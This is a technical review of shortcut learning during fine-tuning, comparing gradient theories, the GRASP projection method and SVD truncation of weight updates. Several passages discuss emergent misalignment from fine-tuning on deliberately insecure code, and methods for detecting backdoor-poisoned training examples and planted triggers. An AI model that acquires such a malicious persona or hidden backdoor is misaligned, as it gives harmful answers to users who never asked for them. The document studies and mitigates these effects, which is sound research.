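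Suppose two clusters of aligned examples each hold 45% of the data, two clusters of counterexamples each hold 5%, and all the means have length 1. With a variance of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.15 and the final weights are 0.82 and 0.33, so the common features keep more influence even after training has converged. With a variance of 0.001, both final weights are close to 1. The formula for the final weights holds without a fixed kernel but assumes squared error. Lim and colleagues conclude from it that max-margin bias, a tendency of cross-entropy training to push the classes apart, is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

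To test the theory on real networks, they define two measures for any way $g$ of assigning the labels 1 and −1 to $n$ training examples:

$$\text{predictability}=\frac{Y\cdot g}{n},\qquad \text{availability}=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the kernel's squared entries. Predictability is high if $g$ agrees with the true labels, and availability is high if $g$ lines up with the patterns with large eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest. In the experiments, the shortcut labels had lower predictability than the true labels but higher availability.

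All of the experiments used images. On Waterbirds, where the background is a shortcut for the type of bird, availability in a pretrained image network was 0.015 higher for the shortcut labels than for the true labels after 1,000 updates. The gap was 0.020 on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, and 0.098 for a small network on digits with colour as the shortcut. Lim and colleagues report that the Waterbirds gap had a spread of 0.045 over five runs, three times the gap itself. With squared error, however, the gap was 0.018 and the spread only 0.008.

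The results for Waterbirds and CelebA are also partly circular, because Lim and colleagues built the shortcut labels from what the trained network predicted for most test images in each group. The network's kernel also changes as it learns, so a match between the kernel and the shortcut labels after 1,000 updates may be a result of shortcut learning as well as a cause.

In another of their experiments, colour was a shortcut for telling dogs from cats. A network trained from scratch gave the shortcut higher availability and relied on it. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes dogs and cats, gave the true labels higher availability and relied more on those. So a pretrained network, the kind used in fine-tuning, doesn't always rely more on a frequent shortcut than on the true labels. Availability fails to explain their result on a version of Waterbirds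 with smaller birds, where an untrained network first learned to call every bird a land bird. The background had lower availability than the true labels, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely.

### Improbable features and GRASP

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, by Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, argues that shortcuts get large gradients because the pretrained model gives them low probability. One of its examples is fine-tuning on programs with hidden security flaws, written as if by a malicious programmer. A pretrained coding model can already write ordinary code, so learning the task requires only moderate gradients. But the model gives little probability to deliberate malice, so the malicious part of the data produces large gradients. After fine-tuning, the model also gives harmful answers to questions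 unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment.

The theory splits each example's gradient at a given weight matrix into a shortcut part and a task part, $g_i=g_i^S+g_i^T$, and makes three assumptions:

1. The shortcut part has the same direction in every example and differs only in size: $g_i^S=\alpha_i\,u_S v_S^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is positive and averages $\bar\alpha$. The unit vector $v_S$ is the signal that the matrix reads, and $u_S$ is the change it writes.
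2. The task part is an average $\mu_T$ plus random noise of size at most $\tau$. The average is spread about evenly over $r_T$ singular directions, because a complex task has many subtopics. Its strongest direction then has a strength of at most $\lVert\mu_T\rVert/\sqrt{r_T}$, where $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ is its overall size.
3. The shortcut part is much larger than the task part: $\bar\alpha\gg\lVert\mu_T\rVert$. It is also much larger than the noise that remains after averaging over $N$ examples, $\tau/\sqrt N$.

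Gilligan-Lee and colleagues sum up the third assumption as "spurious means surprising". They argue for it by splitting the loss into $-\log p(T)$, for the task content $T$, and $-\log p(S\mid T)$, for the shortcut $S$ given that content. In pretraining, $S$ and $T$ were roughly independent, so $p(S\mid T)$ is about as low as $p(S)$, and lowering the second term takes a large change. For harmful personas, safety training may have reduced that probability further.

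From these assumptions they prove that the strongest singular direction of $\Delta W$ is close to the shortcut. If $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top singular vectors, then

$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\,|v_1\cdot v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right).$$

A value of 1 would mean a perfect match. When the proof sums the gradients, the shortcut parts all point the same way and add up to $N\bar\alpha$. The task parts add up to at most $N\lVert\mu_T\rVert/\sqrt{r_T}$ in any one direction, and the noise grows only with $\sqrt N$.

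The theorem holds under a weaker condition than the third assumption. It depends on the shortcut being concentrated in one direction while the task is spread over many. If the dataset is large enough to ignore the noise, the guaranteed match is still 0.6 when the task part is twice the size of the shortcut part but spreads over 100 directions. The guarantee falls to zero when the two parts are equal in size and the task has only four directions. An appendix to the paper accordingly requires only that the shortcut part be much stronger than the task's strongest single direction.

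The method based on this theorem, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, and its only purpose is to supply the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$ of each weight change. The second run starts again from the pretrained model and removes that direction from every gradient before the update:

$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

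GRASP's projection stops fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the shortcut but doesn't remove what the pretrained model already stored along the shortcut direction. AdamW rescales gradients after the projection, so the weight updates could regain some component along that direction. In a check on the medical model, the share of the weight change along that direction fell from 0.718 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.015 with GRASP.

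Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the insecure code, on chats with subtly bad medical advice, and on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. The model they used for the insecure code had 32 billion weights, and the models for the other two datasets had 1.5 billion each.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | 4.0 | 0.0 |
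| Insecure code | Insecure completions, the trained task (%) | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Bad medical advice | Match to the trained style of advice (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Financial substance of answers (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

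The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. GRASP took three passes through the insecure code to reach 92.3%, compared with about two for ordinary fine-tuning. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%. On the financial posts, the pretrained model had a right-leaning probability of 0.336 and a substance score of 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made its financial answers worse.

These results show that GRASP can remove an unwanted trait with little loss of task performance. They support the inequality between the gradients only indirectly, since the experiments measure weight changes and behaviour rather than $g_i^S$ and $g_i^T$. The weight changes have one dominant direction, which accounts for 60% of the variance in the medical model and 63% in the political one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this direction can't be the task, because the coding model kept its task performance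 without it. But GRASP retrains the model, so the model could have relearned the task along other directions. Something similar happened to the persona when they instead blocked a direction found from labelled answers. Raw misalignment rose from 1.0% after one pass to 9.8% after two, as the model learned other ways to encode the persona.

The dominant direction could also reflect anything else the examples share. Reddit posts have a casual style as well as a political slant, and removing the style might be what improved the substance of the financial answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the framing was educational. That makes the malicious framing a likely cause of the misalignment, but it doesn't show how large the framing's gradient was.

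### From personas to shortcut words

A persona differs from a shortcut word in ways that matter for all three assumptions. The malicious persona is present in every training example and always pushes the model the same way. "Spielberg" appears in a fifth of the invented reviews, and its 20 counterexamples push the other way, which breaks the rule that $\alpha_i$ is positive. Its average first gradient is 0.08 per review, compared with 0.5 for a cue that is present and right in every review. The gradient for "excellent" is only 0.03, but the task includes other genuine words. If eight such words each had a gradient of 0.03 on a separate weight, their combined gradient would have length $0.03\sqrt8\approx0.085$. The shortcut would then have the largest gradient of any single word, but not a larger gradient than the task.

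The argument from low probability also changes in a classifier. When a model writes code, its loss includes a term for the malicious style because the model has to generate it. A classifier predicts only the label, and "Spielberg" is part of its input, so its loss has no term like $-\log p(S\mid T)$. The loss depends on how improbable the label is given the whole review, so "Spielberg" should gain most from reviews whose labels the pretrained model predicts poorly, such as lukewarm or mislabelled ones.

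Evidence from language models supports this version of the argument. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured gradients while training a 7-billion-weight model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The size of a token's gradient was roughly proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. They also proved that the size of the gradient on any layer's activations lies between two multiples of $1-\pi$, provided there are limits on how much each layer can shrink or stretch signals. Updating only on tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than updating on the likely tokens themselves did.

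For a classifier that answers with a label token, $1-\pi$ is the size of the residual on the true label. Yang and colleagues therefore confirm in a large model that surprising outputs produce large gradients, but they did not study shortcut words in the input.

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, propose an inequality that seems to contradict this. Writing $\mathcal T_{\text{easy}}$ for common words and phrases and $\mathcal T_{\text{hard}}$ for the rare tokens that carry an argument, they state that

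$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\rVert\;\big|\;y_t\in\mathcal T_{\text{easy}}\big]\;\gg\;\mathbb E\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\rVert\;\big|\;y_t\in\mathcal T_{\text{hard}}\big].$$

Shen and colleagues offer the inequality in a position paper that argues for weighting tokens differently in training. Their reason is that easy tokens are far more frequent and so take up most of the training. But the inequality compares average gradients per token, which don't increase with frequency, and an easy token that the model predicts with probability 0.95 should have a small gradient. The claim is more plausible for total gradients. A thousand easy tokens with gradients of 0.05 that point the same way add up to 50, while ten hard ones with gradients of 0.9 add up to at most 9. The inequality also concerns the tokens a model has to produce, so it has little bearing on a word that a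 classifier only reads.

### When the shortcut is more reliable than the genuine feature

A shortcut may also get the larger gradient because it predicts the training labels better. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyzes this case using a classifier with two inputs, a genuine feature $Z$ and a shortcut $S$. Both inputs and the label are either 1 or −1. The genuine feature matches the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ and the shortcut with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, so $\gamma$ and $\rho$ measure the strength of the two signals. A feature that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 0.6, and one that is right 90% of the time has a strength of 0.8. Given the label, the two features' errors are independent.

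The classifier is a ridge-logistic model, which means that it minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. Li proves that if $\rho>\gamma$, the shortcut ends up with the larger weight, and the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. The proof compares any pair of weights with the same pair swapped:

$$L(w_Z,w_S)-L(w_S,w_Z)=\frac{\rho-\gamma}{2}\,(w_Z-w_S).$$

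If the shortcut has the stronger signal, swapping the two weights improves any solution that gives the genuine feature more weight. The penalty doesn't change this, since it is the same before and after the swap.

The first gradients follow the same rule. When both weights are zero, the gradient is $-\rho/2$ on the shortcut's weight and $-\gamma/2$ on the genuine feature's weight. In this model, then, the classifier ends up relying more on the feature with the larger first gradient. This can fail to hold when one feature is more frequent than the other, as with "Spielberg" and "excellent".

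The genuine feature must be noisy for the switch to happen. If it is always right ($\gamma=1$) and the shortcut is usually but not always right, the shortcut still receives some weight. At $w_S=0$, the gradient for that weight is $-\rho/(1+e^{w_Z})$, so gradient descent raises it for any positive $\rho$. This is not enough to make the classifier follow the shortcut, because Li proves that the genuine feature keeps the larger weight. The classifier therefore makes no errors even when the shortcut fails.

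Whether a switch to the shortcut does harm depends on the shortcut's strength in the test data. In one of Li's simulations, $\gamma$ is 0.55 and $\rho$ is 0.80, so a large enough training sample nearly always produces a classifier that follows the shortcut. If the shortcut's strength falls to −0.30 in the test data, that classifier is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one that follows the genuine feature. If the strength is 0.70, the shortcut classifier does better than the other, with an error rate of 15%.

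Real text contains more than one genuine word that a classifier can use. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time would get more weight than any single word that is right 80% of the time. But if the words' errors are independent and the penalty is small, two such words that indicate the opposite label would outweigh the shortcut, since their combined log-odds are 2.8 against its 2.2. Li's threshold is therefore more relevant to short or ambiguous texts, which contain little genuine evidence. In a pretrained model, the reliability of "excellent" also depends on how well the model interprets it in context, as in "hardly excellent".

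### Methods that look for shortcuts in gradients

If shortcuts leave a recognizable mark on gradients, it should be possible to find them during training and weaken them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, give each training example a ShortcutScore based on two quantities. One is the cosine similarity $A$ between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set where the shortcut doesn't work. The other is $R$, the sum of the gradient sizes for the tokens of the final answer divided by the same sum for all output tokens, including the reasoning steps. The score is

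$$S=\alpha\max(0,\,\tau_A-A)+\beta\max(0,\,R-\tau_R),$$

where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_R$ are thresholds and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The method gives examples with high scores less weight and also removes parts of their gradients.

The tests used a small transformer with 3.2 million weights and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9%. But the score was worse at finding shortcut examples than simply picking the examples that the model predicted with high confidence. Its F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the simpler method.

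The ShortcutScore is weak support for the view that shortcuts have larger gradients than the task. One half of the score measures the gradient's direction. The other half measures its size, but it compares answer tokens with reasoning tokens. A classifier that outputs a single label has no reasoning tokens, so $R$ would be 1 for every example. The validation set also supplies information that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, since every example in it follows the true rule.

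EDGE (enhanced debiased gradient extraction) is more relevant because Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on a lexical shortcut. It computes two gradients at each step. One is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, and the other multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label and $q$ is a setting. The second gradient gives more influence to examples that the model already gets right, on the theory that the shortcut works on those examples. EDGE takes the direction halfway between the two gradients as the task direction, treats the part of the second gradient at right angles to it as the bias, and subtracts a multiple of that part from the ordinary gradient. This turns the update away from the easy examples, which is similar to giving hard examples more weight.

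This relies on the opposite assumption to GRASP. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues identify shortcuts from what the pretrained model assigns low probability, while EDGE identifies them from the examples that the model predicts well. Both assumptions could hold at different stages of training, because examples aligned with a shortcut have large residuals until the model learns it, and then become the easy examples.

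For the lexical test, Li, Zhang and colleagues added "!!" to some hypotheses in SNLI, mostly in examples labelled as entailment, then fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 with LoRA. In the stronger setting, the marker appeared in 22.5% of the entailment examples and 2.5% of the others. In the test data, the marker was equally common in all classes.

| Model | Marker in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary (%) | Worst-group accuracy, EDGE (%) |
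|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Predicts entailment | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| RoBERTa | Equally common in all classes | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| GPT-2 | Predicts entailment | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-2 | Equally common in all classes | 69.3 | 70.6 |

In the second setting, the formula given by Li, Zhang and colleagues makes the marker equally likely in every class. The marker therefore predicts nothing, and the setting works as a control, although they present it as a weaker bias. EDGE helped RoBERTa much more when the marker was a real shortcut, which suggests that EDGE reduced the model's reliance on it. EDGE helped GPT-2 slightly more when the marker was not a shortcut, so its benefit for GPT-2 probably has another source. On ordinary SNLI data, EDGE raised RoBERTa's score on HANS only from 64.5% to 65.2%.

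### What a direct measurement would require

A direct test would compare the gradient pull on a shortcut word with the pull on a genuine word in the same model. Splitting each gradient into a shortcut part and a task part is difficult, because a transformer's weights serve both. A simpler approach is to ask how much one update changes the model's response to each word. Let $x$ be a review with the word and $x'$ the same review with a neutral replacement, and let $D=s(x)-s(x')$ be the difference between their scores. If $G$ is the summed parameter gradient over the training set, one small step changes the difference by about

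$$\Delta D\approx-\eta\,G\cdot\nabla_W D.$$

In the bag-of-words model, if the replacements never occur in the training data, this gives $80\eta$ for "Spielberg" and $30\eta$ for "excellent", the same figures as before. In BERT or a large language model, it would also include the effects of the shared weights.

The experimenter would need to compare the shortcut with genuine task words of the same frequency and reliability. Otherwise, the result would only show that common words get larger summed gradients. The comparison should be repeated throughout training, because the order can reverse once the shortcut has grown, and it should include Adam's actual updates as well as the raw gradients. An artificial marker like "!!" lets the experimenter set the frequency and reliability exactly, while a natural word is more realistic but comes with associations from pretraining. The experimenter would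 also have to remove or replace words at the end of training to check whether those with the largest early gradients or updates have grown most in influence.

Existing measurements cover related cases. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient of each fine-tuning example at a language model's output layer to find examples that an attacker has poisoned with a backdoor. It separates poisoned from clean examples by spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a gradient is spread over its singular directions. This worked in several language models, both with LoRA and with updates to all the weights. A planted cue can therefore change individual gradients detectably, but the change measured here is in the gradient's shape rather than its size. A backdoor also forces an output that nothing else in the text supports. A shortcut word usually appears alongside genuine evidence for the same label,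 so its effect on the gradient should be harder to detect.

Some evidence suggests that large gradients can also work against a shortcut. Working mainly with images, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on shortcuts. They attribute this to counterexamples that the network gets confidently wrong, which have the largest residuals. In the GRASP experiments, the strongest direction of $\Delta W$ seems to carry the shortcut, whereas Sun and Troitskii place the shortcut response of fine-tuned classifiers in the weakest directions.

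## The view that shortcuts sit in the weaker part of the update

Sun and Troitskii propose that the strongest singular directions of $\Delta W$ encode patterns useful across the whole task, while the weaker directions, called the tail, encode weaker and less consistent regularities, such as a link between identity terms and toxicity. If they are right, deleting the tail should make a classifier rely less on shortcuts without making it much worse at its task.

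### Singular value decomposition and truncation

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r\ge0.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the layer's input and each $u_i$ a direction in its output. All have length 1, the $v_i$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $u_i$. For an input vector $x$, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

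$$\Delta W x=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i.$$

So component $i$ measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along $u_i$.

Truncation keeps the first $k$ components and adds them back to the pretrained weights:

$$\widetilde W=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Sun and Troitskii do this separately for each weight matrix, without any further training. They call $k/r$ the retention.

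Suppose a matrix has two components, with singular values 3 and 1. The vector for "excellent" has 0.9 along $v_1$ and 0.1 along $v_2$, and "Spielberg" has the reverse. The two components contribute 2.7 and 0.1 to the response to "excellent", and 0.3 and 0.9 to the response to "Spielberg". Deleting the second component leaves the response to "excellent" almost unchanged and removes most of the response to "Spielberg". The shortcut's response can therefore be in the tail and still be fairly large, because it depends on the input as well as the singular value. For this reason Sun and Troitskii describe their hypothesis as a claim about order and do not say that shortcuts have small singular values.

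### Tests on three models and four datasets

Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned all the weights of three instruction-tuned models: two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. Only one of their four datasets, CivilComments, has a shortcut close to a single word, the mention of an identity group. In the other three, MNLI, FEVER and QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing), the shortcut is overlap between two texts.

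They lowered the retention from 90% to 5% and measured accuracy and the group gap on data with equal numbers from each group. For each model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in the gap that came with an accuracy loss of less than 2 points. The gap fell in all 12 cases, by 23% (Gemma on MNLI) to 68% (the smallest Qwen on CivilComments), and by more than 30% in 11 of them. The best retention was between 5% and 20%.

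Sun and Troitskii describe the reduction on CivilComments as "up to 5×" in their abstract, but the largest reduction they report is 68%, which is about threefold (fivefold would be 80%). Their curve for the same model also shows the gap falling to about 0.3 of its original size while accuracy stays near 0.81, so threefold is the better figure.

Truncation needs no group labels, but finding the best retention does, because the experimenter has to measure the gap. A developer without labels would have to guess the retention. The reported reductions are the best of several settings for each case, so a retention fixed in advance would probably produce smaller reductions.

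Overall accuracy falls only slightly, but accuracy within each group changes more. If aligned examples and counterexamples each make up half of the test data, an accuracy of 81% with a gap of 20 points means 91% on aligned examples and 71% on counterexamples. Cutting the gap to 6 points at the same average gives 84% and 78%. Some loss on aligned examples is expected when a shortcut stops helping, but on data where 90% of examples are aligned, overall accuracy would fall from 89% to 83.4%.

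### Controls

Sun and Troitskii tested whether deleting any large part of $\Delta W$ would have the same effect by keeping only the weakest components (bottom-k) or a random selection (random-k). On CivilComments with the smallest model, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank when they kept the weakest components. Results for random selections fell between those for the weakest and strongest components. The strongest components therefore matter more for the task than an equal number of others.

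Sun and Troitskii also trained LoRA models on CivilComments with ranks from 16 to 256, where the rank is the number of directions LoRA allows in each $\Delta W$. At the same accuracy, truncated full fine-tuning had a smaller gap than LoRA in all three models. Some low-rank LoRA models had small gaps, but they also learned the task less well. Sun and Troitskii suggest that LoRA forces the task and the shortcut into the same few directions. Their comparison shows that limiting the rank during training doesn't remove the shortcut, but they did not truncate the LoRA updates, so it doesn't show how those updates are organized.

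### The IMDB marker test

In another experiment, Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker at the start of every negative IMDB training review and no positive one. Half of the test reviews in each class had the marker. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen model had not been trained on the marker, and its accuracy was about 0.88 with almost no gap. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy to about 0.51 and raised the gap to 0.83. At 5% retention, accuracy was back to 0.87 and the gap was 0.04.

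Sun and Troitskii argue that the marker was the only signal the model could learn from fine-tuning, so the whole update encoded the shortcut and truncating it could only return the model to its starting point. They contrast this with CivilComments, where the gap fell while accuracy stayed level.

But the model had more left to learn than the marker. The reviews still contained all their genuine words, and the pretrained model misclassified about 12% of the reviews. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model with a similar starting accuracy on IMDB (87.6%), and it reached 97.0% on unaltered reviews. More likely, the marker fitted every label, so the residuals shrank before the model had learned much else. The marker did not control every prediction either, since an accuracy of 0.51 with a gap of 0.83 means that the model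 fine-tuned with the marker still got about 9% of the counterexamples right.

Keeping only the strongest 20% of components reduced the gap by only about 24%, so most of the marker's effect survived. Most weight matrices in this model have 896 components, so 20% is about 180 and 5% is about 45. The marker's effect thus depended mainly on components ranked between about 45 and 180. If the single strongest direction had carried the whole effect, the effect would have survived at 5% retention. This inference is uncertain because the marker changes the predicted label only when it moves the model's output across the threshold between the two labels. A weakened response to the marker could remain in the top 45 components and still be too small to outweigh the rest of the review.

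### Removing the shortcut or partly undoing fine-tuning

Truncation also makes $\Delta W$ smaller, which moves the model back towards its pretrained state. That alone can reduce the gap, wherever the shortcut sits in $\Delta W$. Suppose the pretrained model gives "dull" a weight of −2 and "Spielberg" a weight of 0, and fine-tuning adds −1 and 3.5. A review containing both words then scores 0.5, so the model wrongly calls it positive. Halving the whole update gives weights of −2.5 and 1.75, so the review scores −0.75 and the model correctly calls it negative.

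The contrast between CivilComments and the IMDB marker doesn't show whether shortcuts sit in the weaker part of the update, because any method that moves the model back toward a more accurate pretrained model would raise accuracy and lower the gap. The missing control is to multiply the whole update by a number between 0 and 1 and compare the gap with that of a truncated model at the same accuracy. Random-k and bottom-k can't replace this control because they delete the strongest task components, while uniform shrinking only weakens them. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that each reduction may come from removing the tail selectively, from partly reverting to the pretrained model, or from both. They also note that they inferred the tail hypothesis from the effects of truncation, without examining the singular directions, and that they tested only classification.

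*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) includes uniform shrinking in a study of forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen and a Llama model on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. One Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school mathematics problems. Their repair deletes every component whose singular value is below a threshold computed from the median singular value, so setting the threshold requires no data.

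| Result after the repair (%) | Deleting the tail | Uniform shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance recovered | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Accuracy on the trained task, relative to the fine-tuned model | 97.3 | 97.5 |

Shrinking the whole update uniformly recovered nearly as much lost performance as deleting its tail. Deleting the tail had a clearer advantage in preserving what the models had gained. If reliance on shortcuts responds the way forgetting does, much of the fall in the group gap could come just from moving the weights back toward their pretrained values. Abro and Tahir did not measure shortcuts, so this remains a guess.

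They think the tail is mostly noise left over from thousands of small random batches. In one Llama matrix, only 30 of 3,072 singular values were above their threshold, and the rest closely matched the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices.

Sun and Troitskii found that 73–78% of the components were needed to reach 90% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values) in their updates to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For a random matrix the size of these layers in the smallest Qwen (896 by 4,864), the Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 79%. If the updates resemble a random matrix throughout, keeping the top 10% of the components discards about four-fifths of the energy and moves the model a large step back towards its pretrained state.

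A broad spectrum doesn't show what the tail does. The spectra looked almost the same for all five datasets, including the one with the marker. In an audit of a released medical model, *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) also found changes spread over many directions, and it treats the spectrum as a description that can't show which component causes a behaviour. There is no reason to expect pure noise to respond to the word "gay" in particular. If the tail is noise, deleting it may reduce the gap by restoring the pretrained model's understanding of the comments, which would be a different mechanism from the one Sun and Troitskii propose.

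### The claim that rare words have larger gradients

The tail hypothesis assumes that weak and inconsistent cues change the weights less. Java and colleagues, in contrast, claim that rare words affect gradients more than frequent ones. They use this claim to design RegText, a method that inserts shortcut words into a dataset so that models trained on it without permission generalize badly. RegText picks words that are rare but strongly tied to a label.

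Their theoretical argument starts from information theory, where a word that makes up a fraction $f/N$ of a text carries information $-\log(f/N)$, so rarer words carry more. They assume that the gradient on a word's vector is proportional to this information, and conclude that the gradient approaches zero as the word becomes very frequent. But the information measures how surprising the word is, whereas the gradient in a classifier depends on how wrong the predicted label is. Even if the assumption held, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because $-\log(f/N)$ approaches zero only when the word makes up nearly the whole text, a case they exclude.

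Their experimental evidence comes from a small LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, which they trained from scratch on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter texts. They summed each word's gradients over all its occurrences and all of training, and found that the length of this aggregated gradient fell as word frequency rose. Gradients from positive and negative texts cancel in this sum. In the bag-of-words model, a word in 300 positive and 300 negative reviews has a first gradient of zero, while a word in 30 positive reviews and no negative ones has a first gradient of −15. The most frequent words are mostly neutral ones like "the", so their neutrality could explain the pattern. The result doesn't show that a rare shortcut has a larger gradient than an equally reliable frequent one.

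The tests of RegText on large language models don't isolate the effect of rarity either. Fine-tuning a Llama model on a collection of sentiment tasks raised its score by 7.3 points with the original data and by 2.9 points with randomly chosen words inserted, but lowered it by 7.5 points with RegText's words inserted. But RegText inserts its few chosen words throughout the training data, so they are no longer rare when the model learns from them.

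### The strongest direction or the tail

GRASP removes the strongest direction of $\Delta W$ to get rid of a shortcut, while Sun and Troitskii keep that direction and delete the weak ones. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different models, tasks and shortcuts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also advise against applying the theorem behind GRASP where the singular values show no stable gap after the first few. The first singular value was on average 2.3 times the second in their medical models and 2.8 times in their political models. Sun and Troitskii's spectra are broad and show little sign of such a gap.

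One possible explanation is that a shortcut's rank depends on how many directions the genuine task is spread across. Suppose an update contains a component of strength 80 for "Spielberg" and one of strength 30 for each of three genuine words. If the genuine words use separate directions, the shortcut is the strongest component. If they share one direction, they form a single component of strength 90, and the shortcut ranks second. Writing code or giving medical advice covers many subtopics, whereas a sentiment classifier has to separate only two labels, so its task may be more concentrated. This is conjecture, and while it might explain why a shortcut isn't the strongest component, it doesn't explain why one would rank below the first 45 or 180.

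The shortcuts also differ in how many examples carry them. The malicious persona was present in all the insecure code. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is a separate marker word for each class, since a word that appears in every review doesn't distinguish the labels. Identity terms appear in only some comments, point to the wrong label in others, and consist of several different words, so their gradients may partly cancel or spread over several directions. This fits the idea that inconsistent shortcuts end up in the weaker part of the update, but nobody has varied consistency while keeping everything else fixed.

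A cue that appears in only some training examples doesn't necessarily end up in the weaker part of the update. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that leading directions of $\Delta W$ responded to planted trigger strings after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although only some training examples contained the strings. However, those triggers were more consistent than an ordinary shortcut word and changed the model's behaviour far more.

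The difference in training method is better documented. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA with rank 16 or 32, so each $\Delta W$ had at most 16 or 32 nonzero singular values. Sun and Troitskii's method keeps 45 components in most matrices of the smallest Qwen, even at 5% retention. A whole rank-16 update would therefore fit inside what they call the top, with no tail of the kind they delete.

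In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular directions of the complete weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, in RoBERTa classifiers and Llama models. LoRA often added strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the pretrained ones. Full fine-tuning almost never added any among the ten strongest directions. Weakening the intruder dimensions restored much of what the model had forgotten and barely affected its performance on the new task, so LoRA can put unwanted changes in strong directions. But they studied forgetting and decomposed the complete weights rather than $\Delta W$, so it is unknown whether shortcut words follow the same pattern.

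A single gradient can also differ from the accumulated weight change. A shortcut, like "Spielberg" in the invented reviews, can have the largest gradient early in training and then stop growing while genuine words catch up. Adam further weakens the connection between the gradient and the weight change, because its first step uses only the gradient's signs, and replacing the entries of a matrix with their signs usually spreads it over many more singular directions. In LoRA, Adam acts on the small added matrices, so their product stays within the allowed rank. A shortcut could therefore, in principle, have large early gradients and still end up in a weak component of the final update, but neither group logged gradients throughout training to see whether this happens.

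Finally, the two groups tested their directions differently. GRASP retrains the model, while truncation involves no retraining, so the model can't relearn anything. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also deleted the strongest direction from the activations of the finished models, again without retraining. In the medical model, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the score for the trained style of advice fell from 2.28 to 1.18. The direction seems to have encoded part of the task as well as the persona, although the two are hard to separate when the task is itself to give bad advice. In the political model, the same deletion reduced the slant and slightly improved the financial answers.

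### An experiment to separate the explanations

The clearest test would be to plant a word in a dataset and train one copy of a model on it with LoRA and another with full fine-tuning. The pretrained model should still have plenty to learn about the genuine task, unlike in the IMDB marker test. The word could appear in a fifth of the reviews and match the correct label in 90% of those. Throughout training, the experimenter would log the gradients and updates for this word and for a comparable genuine sentiment word.

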